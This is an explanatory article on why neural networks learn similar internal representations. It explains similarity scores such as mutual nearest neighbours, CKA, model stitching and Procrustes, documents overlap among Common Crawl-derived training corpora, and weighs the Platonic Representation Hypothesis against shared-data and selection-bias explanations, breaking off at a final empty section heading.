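# Whether shared web data explains why neural networks learn similar representations

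## What representations are, how they are compared and what data models share

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the units' settings until the network performs a task well, such as predicting the next word of a text or naming the object in a photograph. A trained network represents each input as a list of numbers. Researchers have repeatedly found that inputs whose lists are close together in one network tend to have lists that are close together in another, even when the networks have different designs and were built by different groups. They call this representational similarity or alignment, a use of the word unrelated to aligning AI systems with human aims. They call it convergence when the similarity rises as models become larger or more capable.

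*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on similar representations because they all learn the structure of the same world. The rival explanation is that they learn from much the same data, especially text and images from public web archives. Judging between the two requires some knowledge of how researchers compare networks and what data the networks were trained on.

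### From an input to a vector

A language model receives a sentence as a sequence of integers, one for each token (a word or word fragment). A vision model receives a photograph as pixel values. The first layer transforms these numbers and passes the results to the second, and so on to the output. An input's representation at a given layer, also called its embedding, is the list of the activities of that layer's units. This list, or vector, usually contains several hundred or several thousand numbers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe the standard way to organize these vectors, a table with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of the layer's D units. Language models produce a vector for every token, so a researcher who wants one vector for a whole text has to select one or combine them. Huh and colleagues averaged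 over the tokens because the last token's vector alone gave no strong signal.

Two networks' tables cannot be compared number by number, because the seventeenth unit of one network has no counterpart in the other, and the two layers may not even have the same number of units. More fundamentally, as Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues explain in *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025), the training objectives of embedding models usually depend only on the distances between vectors or on their dot products. A dot product is found by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results; for vectors of equal length, it is larger the more nearly they point the same way. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every distance and dot product unchanged, so the objective keeps the same value. Training therefore leaves the axes undetermined, and two runs can produce the same geometry with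 no numbers in common.

A rotation preserves the relations among inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on this fact. It measures the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network separately, then compares the two tables of similarities. For a thousand inputs, each table has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, however many units the network has. Such a table of dot products is called a kernel, and most scores in this literature compare two kernels in some way.

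Before choosing a score, researchers must decide which differences between representations it should ignore. Reordering the units should not matter, and neither should rotation, for the reason just given. Some researchers wanted to ignore every invertible linear map, including those that stretch some directions and squash others, since the next layer could undo the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues argued against this. They proved that a score that ignores all such maps gives the same result for all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also found that networks from different random starting points develop similar directions of large variation, and a score that ignores stretching discards that information.

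### Two scores, worked by hand

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, is the score behind most claims about the platonic representation hypothesis. Take n inputs and a number k. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours among the other inputs in network A, call the list S_A(i), and do the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

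mKNN = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

Suppose two models each encode the same six words, using one number per word. The distance between two words is then the gap between their numbers. Let k be 2.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 45 | wolf, cat | cat, bicycle | 1 of 2 |
| wolf | 2 | 62 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
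| cat | 4 | 47 | wolf, dog | dog, bicycle | 1 of 2 |
| car | 10 | 23 | lorry, bicycle | lorry, bicycle | 2 of 2 |
| lorry | 11 | 20 | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 2 of 2 |
| bicycle | 14 | 37 | lorry, car | dog, cat | 0 of 2 |

The models share 8 of 12 neighbours, so mKNN is 0.67. Each item's number in column A is very different from its number in column B, and the order is roughly reversed (animals are low in A and high in B), but these differences rightly don't affect the score. The one real difference is that model B places the bicycle nearer to the pets than to the motor vehicles. The score depends heavily on k. The same models score 0.33 at k = 1, and any two models score 1 at k = 5, because every other item is then a neighbour. In a set this small, even random neighbours would score 0.4 on average at k = 2.

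Real studies use more items. Huh and colleagues set k to 10 and compared vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. To compare a vision model with a language model, they needed inputs that exist as both images and text, so they used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. The image goes into one network and the caption into the other, and the score measures how closely the image's neighbours match the caption's. They scored the pairs of layers and kept the highest value, instead of choosing which layers to compare in advance.

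Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of inputs at once. Let K and L be the tables of dot products for the two networks, and let H be the matrix that subtracts averages, so that only departures from the mean count. Then

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) ), where HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace in HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) multiplies each entry of one centred table by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products. The sum is large when pairs that are similar in one network are similar in the other. Dividing by the square root removes the effect of overall scale. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, with values from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tables are identical except for scale.

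For vectors of a single number, CKA reduces to the squared correlation, which is 0.54 for the six words above. If the wolf in model B moves from 62 to 620, nobody's nearest neighbours change, so mKNN stays at 0.67, but CKA falls to 0.23 because one distant item now dominates the table. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of one modality (one kind of data, such as images). They preferred mKNN because, they argued, the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. The argument is reasonable, but a high mKNN establishes only that networks share local neighbourhoods, and their large-scale layouts may still differ.

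### Joining two networks, and fitting a rotation

Kernel scores describe geometry without testing whether one network could use another's vectors. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi devised in 2015, does test that. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, take two trained networks, freeze both, and send an input through the early layers of one. A simple trainable map then carries the resulting vector into the late layers of the other, which produce the answer. The researchers train only the map, and call the remaining loss of performance the stitching penalty:

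penalty = min over maps s of loss(late layers of A ∘ s ∘ early layers of B) − loss(A)

A penalty near zero means that A's late layers can use the output of B's early layers after the simple map is applied. The map has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random settings to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

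Stitching has some advantages over CKA. Its penalty is easy to interpret because it can be expressed as a loss of accuracy, such as three percentage points. If a network had a thousand extra units carrying random noise, its CKA with other networks would drop, but a stitching map would discard the noise. Stitching can also show that network B's early layers improve network A, even when the reverse swap harms B. In one comparison between image networks trained with human labels and networks of the same design trained without them, the error penalty from stitching was at most about 5 per cent, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

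A successful stitch does not prove that the two representations match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that, in small image networks, a convolutional stitch could reach high accuracy even when it joined a late layer of the sending network to a much earlier layer of the receiving one. They suspect that the stitch was finding a different set of vectors that happened to give similar results. Stitching therefore tests whether a representation is sufficient for a task, which is a weaker property than having the same shape.

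Fitting a rotation is stricter. The researcher looks for the orthogonal map Q, which can only rotate or reflect, that minimises ‖QX − Y‖, where X holds the vectors of one network and Y the corresponding vectors of the other. This problem, called orthogonal Procrustes, has an exact solution that needs no training. If the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. Because Q cannot bend or stretch the clouds of points, a good fit means that the two already had nearly the same shape. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) recounts how language researchers used the technique to match word vectors across languages before others applied it to whole networks.

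Maystre and colleagues showed how similar kernels guarantee a rotation that brings two sets of vectors closer together. If the dot products in two sets of D-number vectors differ by δ (the root mean square over all pairs), some rotation brings corresponding vectors to within a mean squared distance of √(2D) · δ. This guarantee is weak for long vectors. For unit vectors of 768 numbers, a discrepancy of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.39, compared with a squared distance of about 2 between unrelated unit vectors. A discrepancy of 0.05 gives a bound of 1.96, which excludes almost nothing. Real fits can be much better than this worst case. The same team trained a film-recommendation model four times, on six-month windows of ratings that each began a month after the last. Using one version's vectors to search for similar films among another's failed without a rotation, but with one, retrieval was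 better than under any other alignment method they tried. Adjacent windows shared five of their six months of ratings, so the shape persisted across runs that had most of their data in common.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the method's main practical limits: the vectors of both networks must have the same length, the relation between them must be linear, and researchers must supply or infer matching pairs of inputs. When the lengths differ, researchers usually compress both sets of vectors to a common length first. They also fit the rotation on one set of inputs and measure the match on another, because a Q with enough free parameters would overstate the match on the inputs used to fit it.

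### The archive behind the training sets

These scores do not show why two networks are similar. Finding out requires looking at the training data, and most of the documented data comes originally from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A non-profit foundation collects the pages with automated software and releases them in instalments called snapshots or dumps. The archive is a large sample of the web, not a full copy. Raw snapshots are full of menus, spam and repeated text, so the makers of a training corpus extract the readable text, discard pages that are in the wrong language or of poor quality, and remove duplicates. Corpora that start from the same snapshots differ mainly in how their makers carry out these steps.

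Many large training datasets are drawn from Common Crawl. C4, which Google researchers introduced to train their T5 models, contains 360 million web documents, according to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a dataset built from 99 snapshots, from 2013 to 2024, with 4.4 trillion tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion that language models generated from such text. Common Crawl also supplied most of the pretraining corpus in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model with unusually detailed data documentation. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues use developers' own papers to list GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi as models that trained on subsets of Common Crawl. GPT, Llama and PaLM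 also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books.

Some image datasets, like many text datasets, start from Common Crawl. To build the LAION datasets, which many open image-text models trained on, researchers searched Common Crawl's page records for images that had a text description in the page's code. They downloaded the images from their original addresses and kept the pairs in which the image and description matched according to OpenAI's CLIP model. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) audits LAION alongside text datasets, using the same tools to count duplicates in LAION's English portion as in C4 and similar datasets. A vision model trained on LAION and a language model trained on C4 may have learned from the same websites, even though they share no training files.

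The fullest counts of documents shared between separately built corpora are for languages other than English. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) pools public corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and searches for near-copies, defined as documents whose overlapping five-character strings are at least about 80 per cent the same. The largest overlap between two corpora is 9.19 billion tokens, in 13.3 million documents, shared by the Turkish parts of FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which separate teams built. This figure seems to be an undercount that leaves out text also found in a third corpus, because the ten pairwise overlaps for Turkish add up to 26 billion tokens, the total the paper gives for text in exactly two corpora. Another 29.5 billion Turkish tokens occur in three or more of the five corpora. By the paper's counts, about half of FineWeb-2's Turkish documents (46.5 million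 of 90.2 million, after quality filtering) have a near-copy in at least one of the other corpora.

They also report that more than 40 per cent of tokens across the major Arabic corpora are duplicates between sources. That figure matches the share of text removed when they deduplicate the whole pool, which also removes near-copies within a single corpus, so it may include duplication within corpora. The share of distinct text that two or more corpora retained is a cleaner measure. It is 30 per cent in Arabic (54.1 of 177.8 billion tokens), 33 per cent in Turkish and 36 per cent in Hindi. The overlap varies with the source. FinePDFs, which is made from PDF files instead of web pages, shares under 1 per cent of its Arabic documents with the rest (5,551 of roughly 680,000).

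For English the documented figure is lower. *Zyda-2* (2024) combined four collections, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and removing documents that recurred across them cut about 11 per cent of the tokens and 13 per cent of the documents. These percentages are hard to convert into a share of distinct text, because about 80 per cent of both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM consisted of internal duplicates, which inflated the total. The repetition comes partly from the archive itself. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that different Common Crawl dumps overlap significantly because the crawler returns to the same addresses and finds the page unchanged, so two teams that choose different years do not necessarily get different text. When the Olmo 3 team cleaned its own pool, it found that 67 per cent of 38.7 billion documents were duplicates.

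All these counts cover corpora that anyone can download. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their training documents, or a breakdown of sources and filters precise enough for an outsider to repeat such a count. Training data can also be unavailable for models with public weights. Meta, for example, lets anyone download Llama's parameters but has not released the text used to train them. The missing data for these open-weight models matters more to the debate over convergence, because comparing representations requires access to a model's internal activity, so researchers work almost entirely with models whose weights are public. For many of the networks they compare, the degree of overlap in training data must therefore be inferred.

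### What "independently trained" means

Papers on convergence often describe their networks as independently trained. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) applies the phrase to 44 public models: 25 vision networks, trained by six methods, and 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families. These networks come from separate training runs, often in different organisations and with different designs, but nobody ensured that their training data were separate. As a baseline, the researchers used networks with random weights. This shows how much similarity the architecture produces without training, but it cannot separate similarity that comes from learning about the same world from similarity that comes from training on the same web pages.

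Huh and colleagues state their hypothesis for networks trained "on different data and modalities", but the models they compared fit that description to varying degrees. Of the 78 vision models, 60 were trained on individual image sets, many of them synthetic, so their data differed considerably. To compare vision with language, they downloaded well-known public models, whose training datasets have different names and often different formats but may still come from the same web crawl.

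Two datasets can also be related in ways less visible than shared documents. Corpora with no page in common could still reflect the same habits in what people choose to write down, photograph and publish. The question is how much of the similarity between networks would remain if their data shared neither documents nor those habits.

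## The case that models converge on the structure of the world

If Huh and colleagues are right, much of the similarity between networks should survive even when their training data have little in common, because the data still come from the same world. In their argument, Z is the world. A camera turns part of Z into an image, X, and a person who describes the same scene produces a text, Y. Images and text are therefore both projections of Z, and a network has to recover something about Z to model either one well. As networks grow and train on more data and more tasks, they recover more of Z, so their representations become more alike.

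"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," by Huh and colleagues, defines "reality" narrowly as the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data, meaning how likely those events are to occur, separately and together. A model of this distribution would capture that apples tend to appear near orchards and kitchens, but it need not contain any account of what an apple is. The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. In a footnote, the paper allows that the distribution of observations may itself be the platonic reality, with no further state of the world behind it.

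*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, that models may converge toward a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading is easier to defend but considerably weaker, because for a language model trained on web pages, that structure includes people's decisions about what to write.

The hypothesis is that capable networks come to represent things alike and that the representation they share reflects the statistics of the world. Measurements of similarity can support the first claim, but the second needs its own argument.

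### Older versions of the idea

The claim that neural networks learn similar representations is about a decade old. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the same design on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting values. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accuracy. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated most closely with its own. The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. The two networks shared a core set of features, but each had also learned some rarer ones that the other lacked.

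Bansal and colleagues later described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. If the second scenario is right, researchers should be able to plug the early layers of one good network into another with little loss of performance, and layers from a better network should improve a weaker one. Bansal and colleagues' stitching experiments supported both predictions. When they joined networks that differed only in their random starting weights, error rose by at most about 3 per cent. Huh and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the Anna Karenina scenario, adding that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality.

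These earlier experiments give that addition little support. The four networks of 2015 were trained on identical data, and the networks that Bansal and colleagues stitched together were trained on the same dataset or different subsets of it. The results show that random starting points and training methods matter less than one might expect, but the experiments didn't test what happens with images from another source.

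Huh and colleagues draw on convergent realism, a view in the philosophy of science, for their claim about the world. According to the philosopher Resnik, convergent realists typically hold that mature sciences get progressively closer to the truth about a world that does not depend on our thoughts or theories. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Huh and colleagues compare networks to scientists who converge on the truth through observation, writing that "our position is that deep nets work similarly".

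The comparison faces an old objection. Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that many successful past theories relied on terms that we now believe refer to nothing, which would make success a poor guide to truth. Hardin and Rosenberg answered in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) that a theory might still be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. Whoever is right, scientists have an advantage over networks. They can design an experiment to try to refute a theory, while a network in ordinary pretraining is trained on whatever data it is given. Much of that data is human writing, which is hardly a world independent of our thoughts.

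### The comparison of 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues tested whether more competent vision models are more alike. They compared 78 models, including 17 vision transformers that ranged from very small to very large and covered four training methods, and one network with random weights. The other 60 were smaller convolutional networks, each trained on a single image set such as ImageNet or Places-365 (photographs of scenes).

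To measure competence, the researchers used the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its representations. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by competence and computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) within each group, using Places-365 photographs. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were.

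The hypothesis predicts this trend, but the design does not separate competence from training data. A network trained only on synthetic patterns will probably do badly on photographs, and it will probably also resemble other networks less because its training images were unlike theirs. The strongest models are likely to be the large transformers, and several of these learned from versions of ImageNet, so shared photographs could explain why they are alike. A better comparison would match networks for competence while varying their data.

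### Images compared with captions

Similarities between vision and language models are harder to explain by shared data, because a network trained only on text and one trained only on images cannot have learned from the same files. Huh and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on captioned Wikipedia images. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision transformers had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, to fill in hidden parts of images (masked autoencoding), to match images to text (CLIP), or by a method that needs no labels (DINOv2).

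Huh and colleagues measured language skill as 1 minus bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. The test text was 4 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The language models' similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score, and better vision models were also more similar to the language models. The highest similarity was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has since challenged the finding on technical grounds.

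The language models whose representations were most similar to those of DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on Hellaswag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Huh and colleagues expected this if the models are approaching an accurate representation of reality. But larger models tend to do better on such tests for many reasons, so the correlation adds little evidence for that view.

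Other work they cite supports the idea that text carries information about the visible world. Merullo and colleagues (2022) found that a language model could caption images and answer questions about them when a single linear projection connected it to a vision model. Sharma and colleagues (2024) asked language models trained only on text to write code that draws pictures. A vision network trained only on those pictures learned decent visual representations.

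This is the best evidence in the paper for the hypothesis, though shared data could still play a part in three ways. The OpenWebText score measures how well a model predicts web pages, so the upward trend shows that models with a closer fit to web text are more similar to vision models, which is consistent with either explanation. The test captions come from Wikipedia, which was part of Llama's training data, so some of the language models may have seen them. And what a network learns from evidently affects the score, because CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was more similar to the language models than the other vision models were, but lost some of that similarity when developers trained it further on ImageNet labels.

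### Joining an ImageNet network to a Places network

Huh and colleagues also cite an older experiment that did vary the training data. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) replaced the early layers of AlexNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, with those of another network trained on ImageNet, Places or a mixture of the two. A trainable stitching layer joined the two parts. The table gives the share of ImageNet test photographs that each combined network misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 0.43 of them.

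| Layers replaced, up to | Donor trained on ImageNet | Donor trained on both | Donor trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Layer 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Layer 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Layer 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Huh and colleagues conclude that an ImageNet model can be aligned with a Places model "while maintaining good performance", which they read as a level of independence from data. The first two rows support this conclusion. Early layers detect edges and simple textures, which are much the same in any photograph, and exchanging these layers adds almost no error. But by the fifth layer, the Places donor adds 22 percentage points of error, while the ImageNet donor adds 7. Lenc and Vedaldi themselves described the deeper Places layers as substantially less compatible.

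The column for the mixed donor is the most informative. Adding ImageNet photographs to the Places training set cut the extra error from 22 points to 9, as one would expect if similarity in the deeper layers depends on similarity in the data. The test is not clean, because the donors differed in their tasks as well as their images. Places networks learn to name scenes, while ImageNet networks mostly name objects. Still, an error rate of 0.65 is far better than guessing among a thousand categories, so even the deep layers of the Places network carried much information that AlexNet could use.

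The stitching layer, which Lenc and Vedaldi trained on ImageNet photographs, may account for some of that success. A stitch may also succeed without reproducing the vectors that the later layers originally received, as Hernandez and colleagues suspected in their experiments. On balance, the experiment suggests that simple visual features are independent of the training data and that more specialised ones are not.

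### Many tasks leave fewer workable representations

Huh and colleagues also offer reasons to expect convergence, which they derive from the way developers train networks. Training looks for

f* = argmin over f in F of E_{x ∼ dataset}[L(f, x)] + R(f)

Here F is the set of functions the network can compute, L is the loss on an example x, E is the average over the dataset, and R is an optional penalty on complicated solutions. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" identifies three pressures toward convergence, from the data and tasks, the size of F, and a preference for simple functions.

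Adding tasks can shrink the set of workable representations but never enlarge it, because any representation that works for ten tasks also works for the first five, while one that works for those five may fail on the rest. For example, suppose a network represents each of the six words compared earlier by one number and has to answer every question with a single cut-off. Models A and B can both separate living things from non-living ones. Model A cannot also separate things with engines from things without, because it places the car and the lorry between the animals and the bicycle. Any model that passes both tests has to put the motor vehicles at one end, the animals at the other and the bicycle in between, as model B does.

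The contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed it in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* for comparing networks with brains. Huh and colleagues extend it to data, since each training example adds a constraint. They also note that many training objectives combine a large number of tasks. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text, for instance, requires some knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and geography.

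Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved a version of the principle. Their theorem concerns two networks of similar layered design that solve the same task. One network has d units in a given layer, and any network of that design needs at least m units in that layer to solve the task. If a linear map carries one network's activity into the other's at that layer and at the next, then at least m/d of the first network's units in that layer have an individual counterpart in the other, up to a change of scale. For example, if the layer has 512 units and the task requires 384, at least three quarters of the layer's units match. A further theorem shows that, in networks with the minimum number of units, a linear match at the last layer implies a linear match at every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably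 inevitable".

The theorems assume that both networks solve the same task on the same inputs, which is the assumption in dispute. Two hard tasks may each have few solutions but none in common. Suppose a third model of the six words had to identify which things are alive and which are wild. It would have to put the wolf at one end, but could place the bicycle anywhere among the vehicles. Adding tasks narrows the choice for each network, but doesn't guarantee that networks with different tasks learn the same representation. Large networks also have many more units than they need, so the theorems' guarantee may be weak in practice.

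Huh and colleagues connect this pressure to the world by arguing that a model which improves on its dataset also improves on reality, a change they write as a step from x ∼ dataset to x ∼ reality. A larger sample does give better knowledge of the population it comes from, but the population for a web crawl is web pages, so a larger crawl gives better knowledge of what people put online. Huh and colleagues also treat this material as a constraint, because only a fairly small range of solutions can fit all the data once models learn from it at internet scale. A defender of the shared-data explanation could make the same argument. The pressure from tasks favours the explanation based on the world's structure only if constraints from separate sources still lead to the same representation, since the world would then be the most obvious thing those sources have in common.

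### Larger models can reach the common optimum

The pressure from capacity arises because larger networks can compute a wider range of functions. Suppose one representation is the best possible for a given objective. Two small networks may both be unable to compute it and so learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to compute it or something close to it, so they learn similar representations even if their designs differ. For networks with different objectives, the argument requires that those objectives have similar optima.

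This would explain why similarity rises with size, but not why the networks share an optimum. The optimum depends on the training objective, which is an average over the dataset. If two datasets have the same optimum, larger networks should converge on it, whether the datasets agree because they describe the same world or because they contain the same pages. If the optima differ, larger networks should get closer to their separate optima and may become less similar. A rise in similarity with size therefore helps identify the cause only when the networks have learned from different data.

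*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation depends on both the trained model and the inputs a researcher feeds it. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what "Platonic object" representations are supposed to converge to.

### Networks favour simple solutions

Capacity alone could also work against convergence, since a network with a billion parameters can fit the same data in many ways, some of them needlessly complicated. Huh and colleagues answer that networks tend towards simple fits. Developers encourage this with weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Networks seem to tend towards simple fits even without these methods, and Huh and colleagues propose that the tendency strengthens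 with size. Large networks would then arrive at similar solutions.

A preference for simple solutions leads networks to the structure of the world only if the world is simple. Huh and colleagues make this assumption openly, citing the view that the fundamental laws of nature are simple functions. But the simplest fit to a dataset can reflect the dataset rather than the world. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a network can find many cows by detecting green. A second network with the same photographs and the same preference for simplicity will learn to do this too, and the two would agree because of how people photograph cows.

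A shared preference may also come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity. Versions with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612. The paper attributes a substantial part of the similarity to the common transformer architecture and concludes that training makes the models less alike. A few outlying vectors can strongly affect CKA, so the result may not hold for measures based on nearest neighbours. It still shows that networks can have highly similar representations before they learn anything about the world or the web.

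### Where the authors expect no convergence

Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that have to do well at many tasks. A network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, and a narrow task may reward shortcuts unrelated to reality. Their mathematical argument, which equates similarity with how often things occur together, holds strictly only if each kind of data preserves all the information in the underlying events. Images and captions lose some of it, so Huh and colleagues expect similarity to stop at a ceiling set by the information that two kinds of data share. In a preliminary test, longer captions raised the similarity score, which fits this expectation. They also grant that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push models toward similar designs.

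These limits are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. If networks trained on different data learn dissimilar representations, a defender can reply that the data were too poor or the tasks too few. A test that both sides could accept would need broadly capable networks trained on rich data from separate sources. Few of the networks that Huh and colleagues compared clearly meet both conditions.

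## The case that shared data explains the convergence

A network learns about the world only from its training data, which people made and collected. If two networks have similar representations, the most obvious explanation is therefore that their data was similar. This explanation is also hard to rule out, because nearly all the networks that researchers have compared learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people took.

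*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates four easily confused claims: embeddings have a common structure, this structure is growing, it represents the world accurately, and it represents the fundamental structure of reality. Someone who attributes the convergence to shared data can accept the first two claims. The disagreement starts with the third, because networks could agree closely and still share the same errors about the world.

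Two training sets might contain the same documents, include text generated by the same earlier model, or share only the habits of the people who produced them. Each possibility works differently and leads to different predictions.

### The same documents

The capacity argument of Huh and colleagues works just as well if networks learn to model a shared set of web pages rather than the world. Two datasets that contain mostly the same items have almost the same optimum, so larger networks should become more alike as they approach it. Li and colleagues propose document overlap as a cause, and they found that similarity between small networks tends to rise with the share of items their datasets have in common.

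The premise that training data is shared is realistic, since about a third of the distinct text in public Arabic, Turkish and Hindi corpora occurs in more than one of them. But networks do not seem to need common items to learn similar representations. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on separate sets of face images still had markedly similar representations. They count this in favour of their hypothesis, but it weakens the case for document overlap in particular, since no photograph appeared in both sets. The similarity must instead come from how people photograph faces or from what faces have in common.

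Whole corpora can also be interchangeable for some purposes. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) derives statistical signatures of benchmark tasks from web text, and the signatures from two large public corpora, RedPajama and Dolma, correlate strongly. The paper attributes this to developers drawing on the same "underlying data universe". RedPajama and Dolma share some sources, so the correlation could come from repeated pages or from a general similarity between large samples of the web.

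### The same habits of selection

Two datasets with no item in common can still be samples from one process. Let p(z) be how often an event z happens, and s(z) the chance that someone records and publishes it. The event then turns up in a dataset in proportion to

q(z) ∝ p(z) · s(z)

Neural networks learn q, the distribution of their training data, which differs from p, the distribution of events in the world, because people select what to record. The platonic representation hypothesis attributes the networks' agreement to p, which is the same for all of them. The shared-selection explanation attributes much of it to people's selection, s, which will be similar for any two datasets that come from the same sort of people.

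An invented example shows how much s can make q differ from p. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow (say, 1 time in 100) but often mention that one is green (1 time in 5), so their captions will describe 9 bananas as yellow and 20 as green. Two language models trained on separate halves of a large collection of such captions will both represent bananas as usually green, even though they have no training captions in common.

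This kind of omission is called reporting bias, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) documents it in real data. The paper uses research on how people communicate to predict what captions will leave out, and confirms that public image-text datasets lack this information. Contrastive and generative vision-language models both do badly at reasoning that depends on it. Giving caption writers different instructions can bring back some of the missing information, so the gap comes at least partly from habit. The study shows that a common habit can leave the same gap in different models. It measures performance rather than representational similarity, so it doesn't show how much of the measured convergence such habits explain.

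Models may also share mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that language models from four makers overstate and understate the same features of writing systems, and attributes this to the web text they all learn from. But this is a single preprint, and it examines the models' outputs, not their representations. Training on human feedback could also make chatbots answer alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises this as a possible explanation for the correlated forecasting errors of three chatbots.

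*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026), a neuroscience paper, gives the fullest statement of the selection argument. Umwelt is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, so its Umwelt differs from a person's in the same garden. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, training data and objective. On this account, two systems develop similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap. They overlap a great deal for the networks in convergence studies, which "all inhabit a human-centric Umwelt". Vision models learn from images that people took of the places where people live, and often sort them into categories that people named. Most studies of vision use collections such as ImageNet and COCO, which consist of still,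 fairly low-resolution colour photographs.

Bosch and colleagues allow for universal representations. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so most animals may represent obstacles somehow. But they claim that similarity will usually be partial and that the differences will be systematic, whereas they take the platonic view to imply that differences are noise or incomplete learning. Their main evidence is that perception varies among animals and people, and that networks are known to differ from humans. For example, many vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. This evidence doesn't show what two networks would learn from separate but equally rich sources of data. The account is also flexible, since researchers can attribute almost any similarity to some constraint that two systems share. To test it, they would have to specify beforehand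 which constraints matter, then train networks that differ in them.

A deeper difficulty is that p and s are not independent. People write about rain because it rains. Photographs of cows show grass partly because photographers like meadows and partly because cows stand in them. Researchers cannot divide a similarity score between the two causes without changing how people select data while keeping the world the same. A defender of the platonic view could adopt the modest reading of the hypothesis, which counts people's habits as part of what generates the data, but that concedes most of what is in dispute. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) extends this idea, arguing that if trained networks mainly reflect the structure of their data, studying language models may teach us something about ourselves, because language comes from people.

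### Text from earlier models

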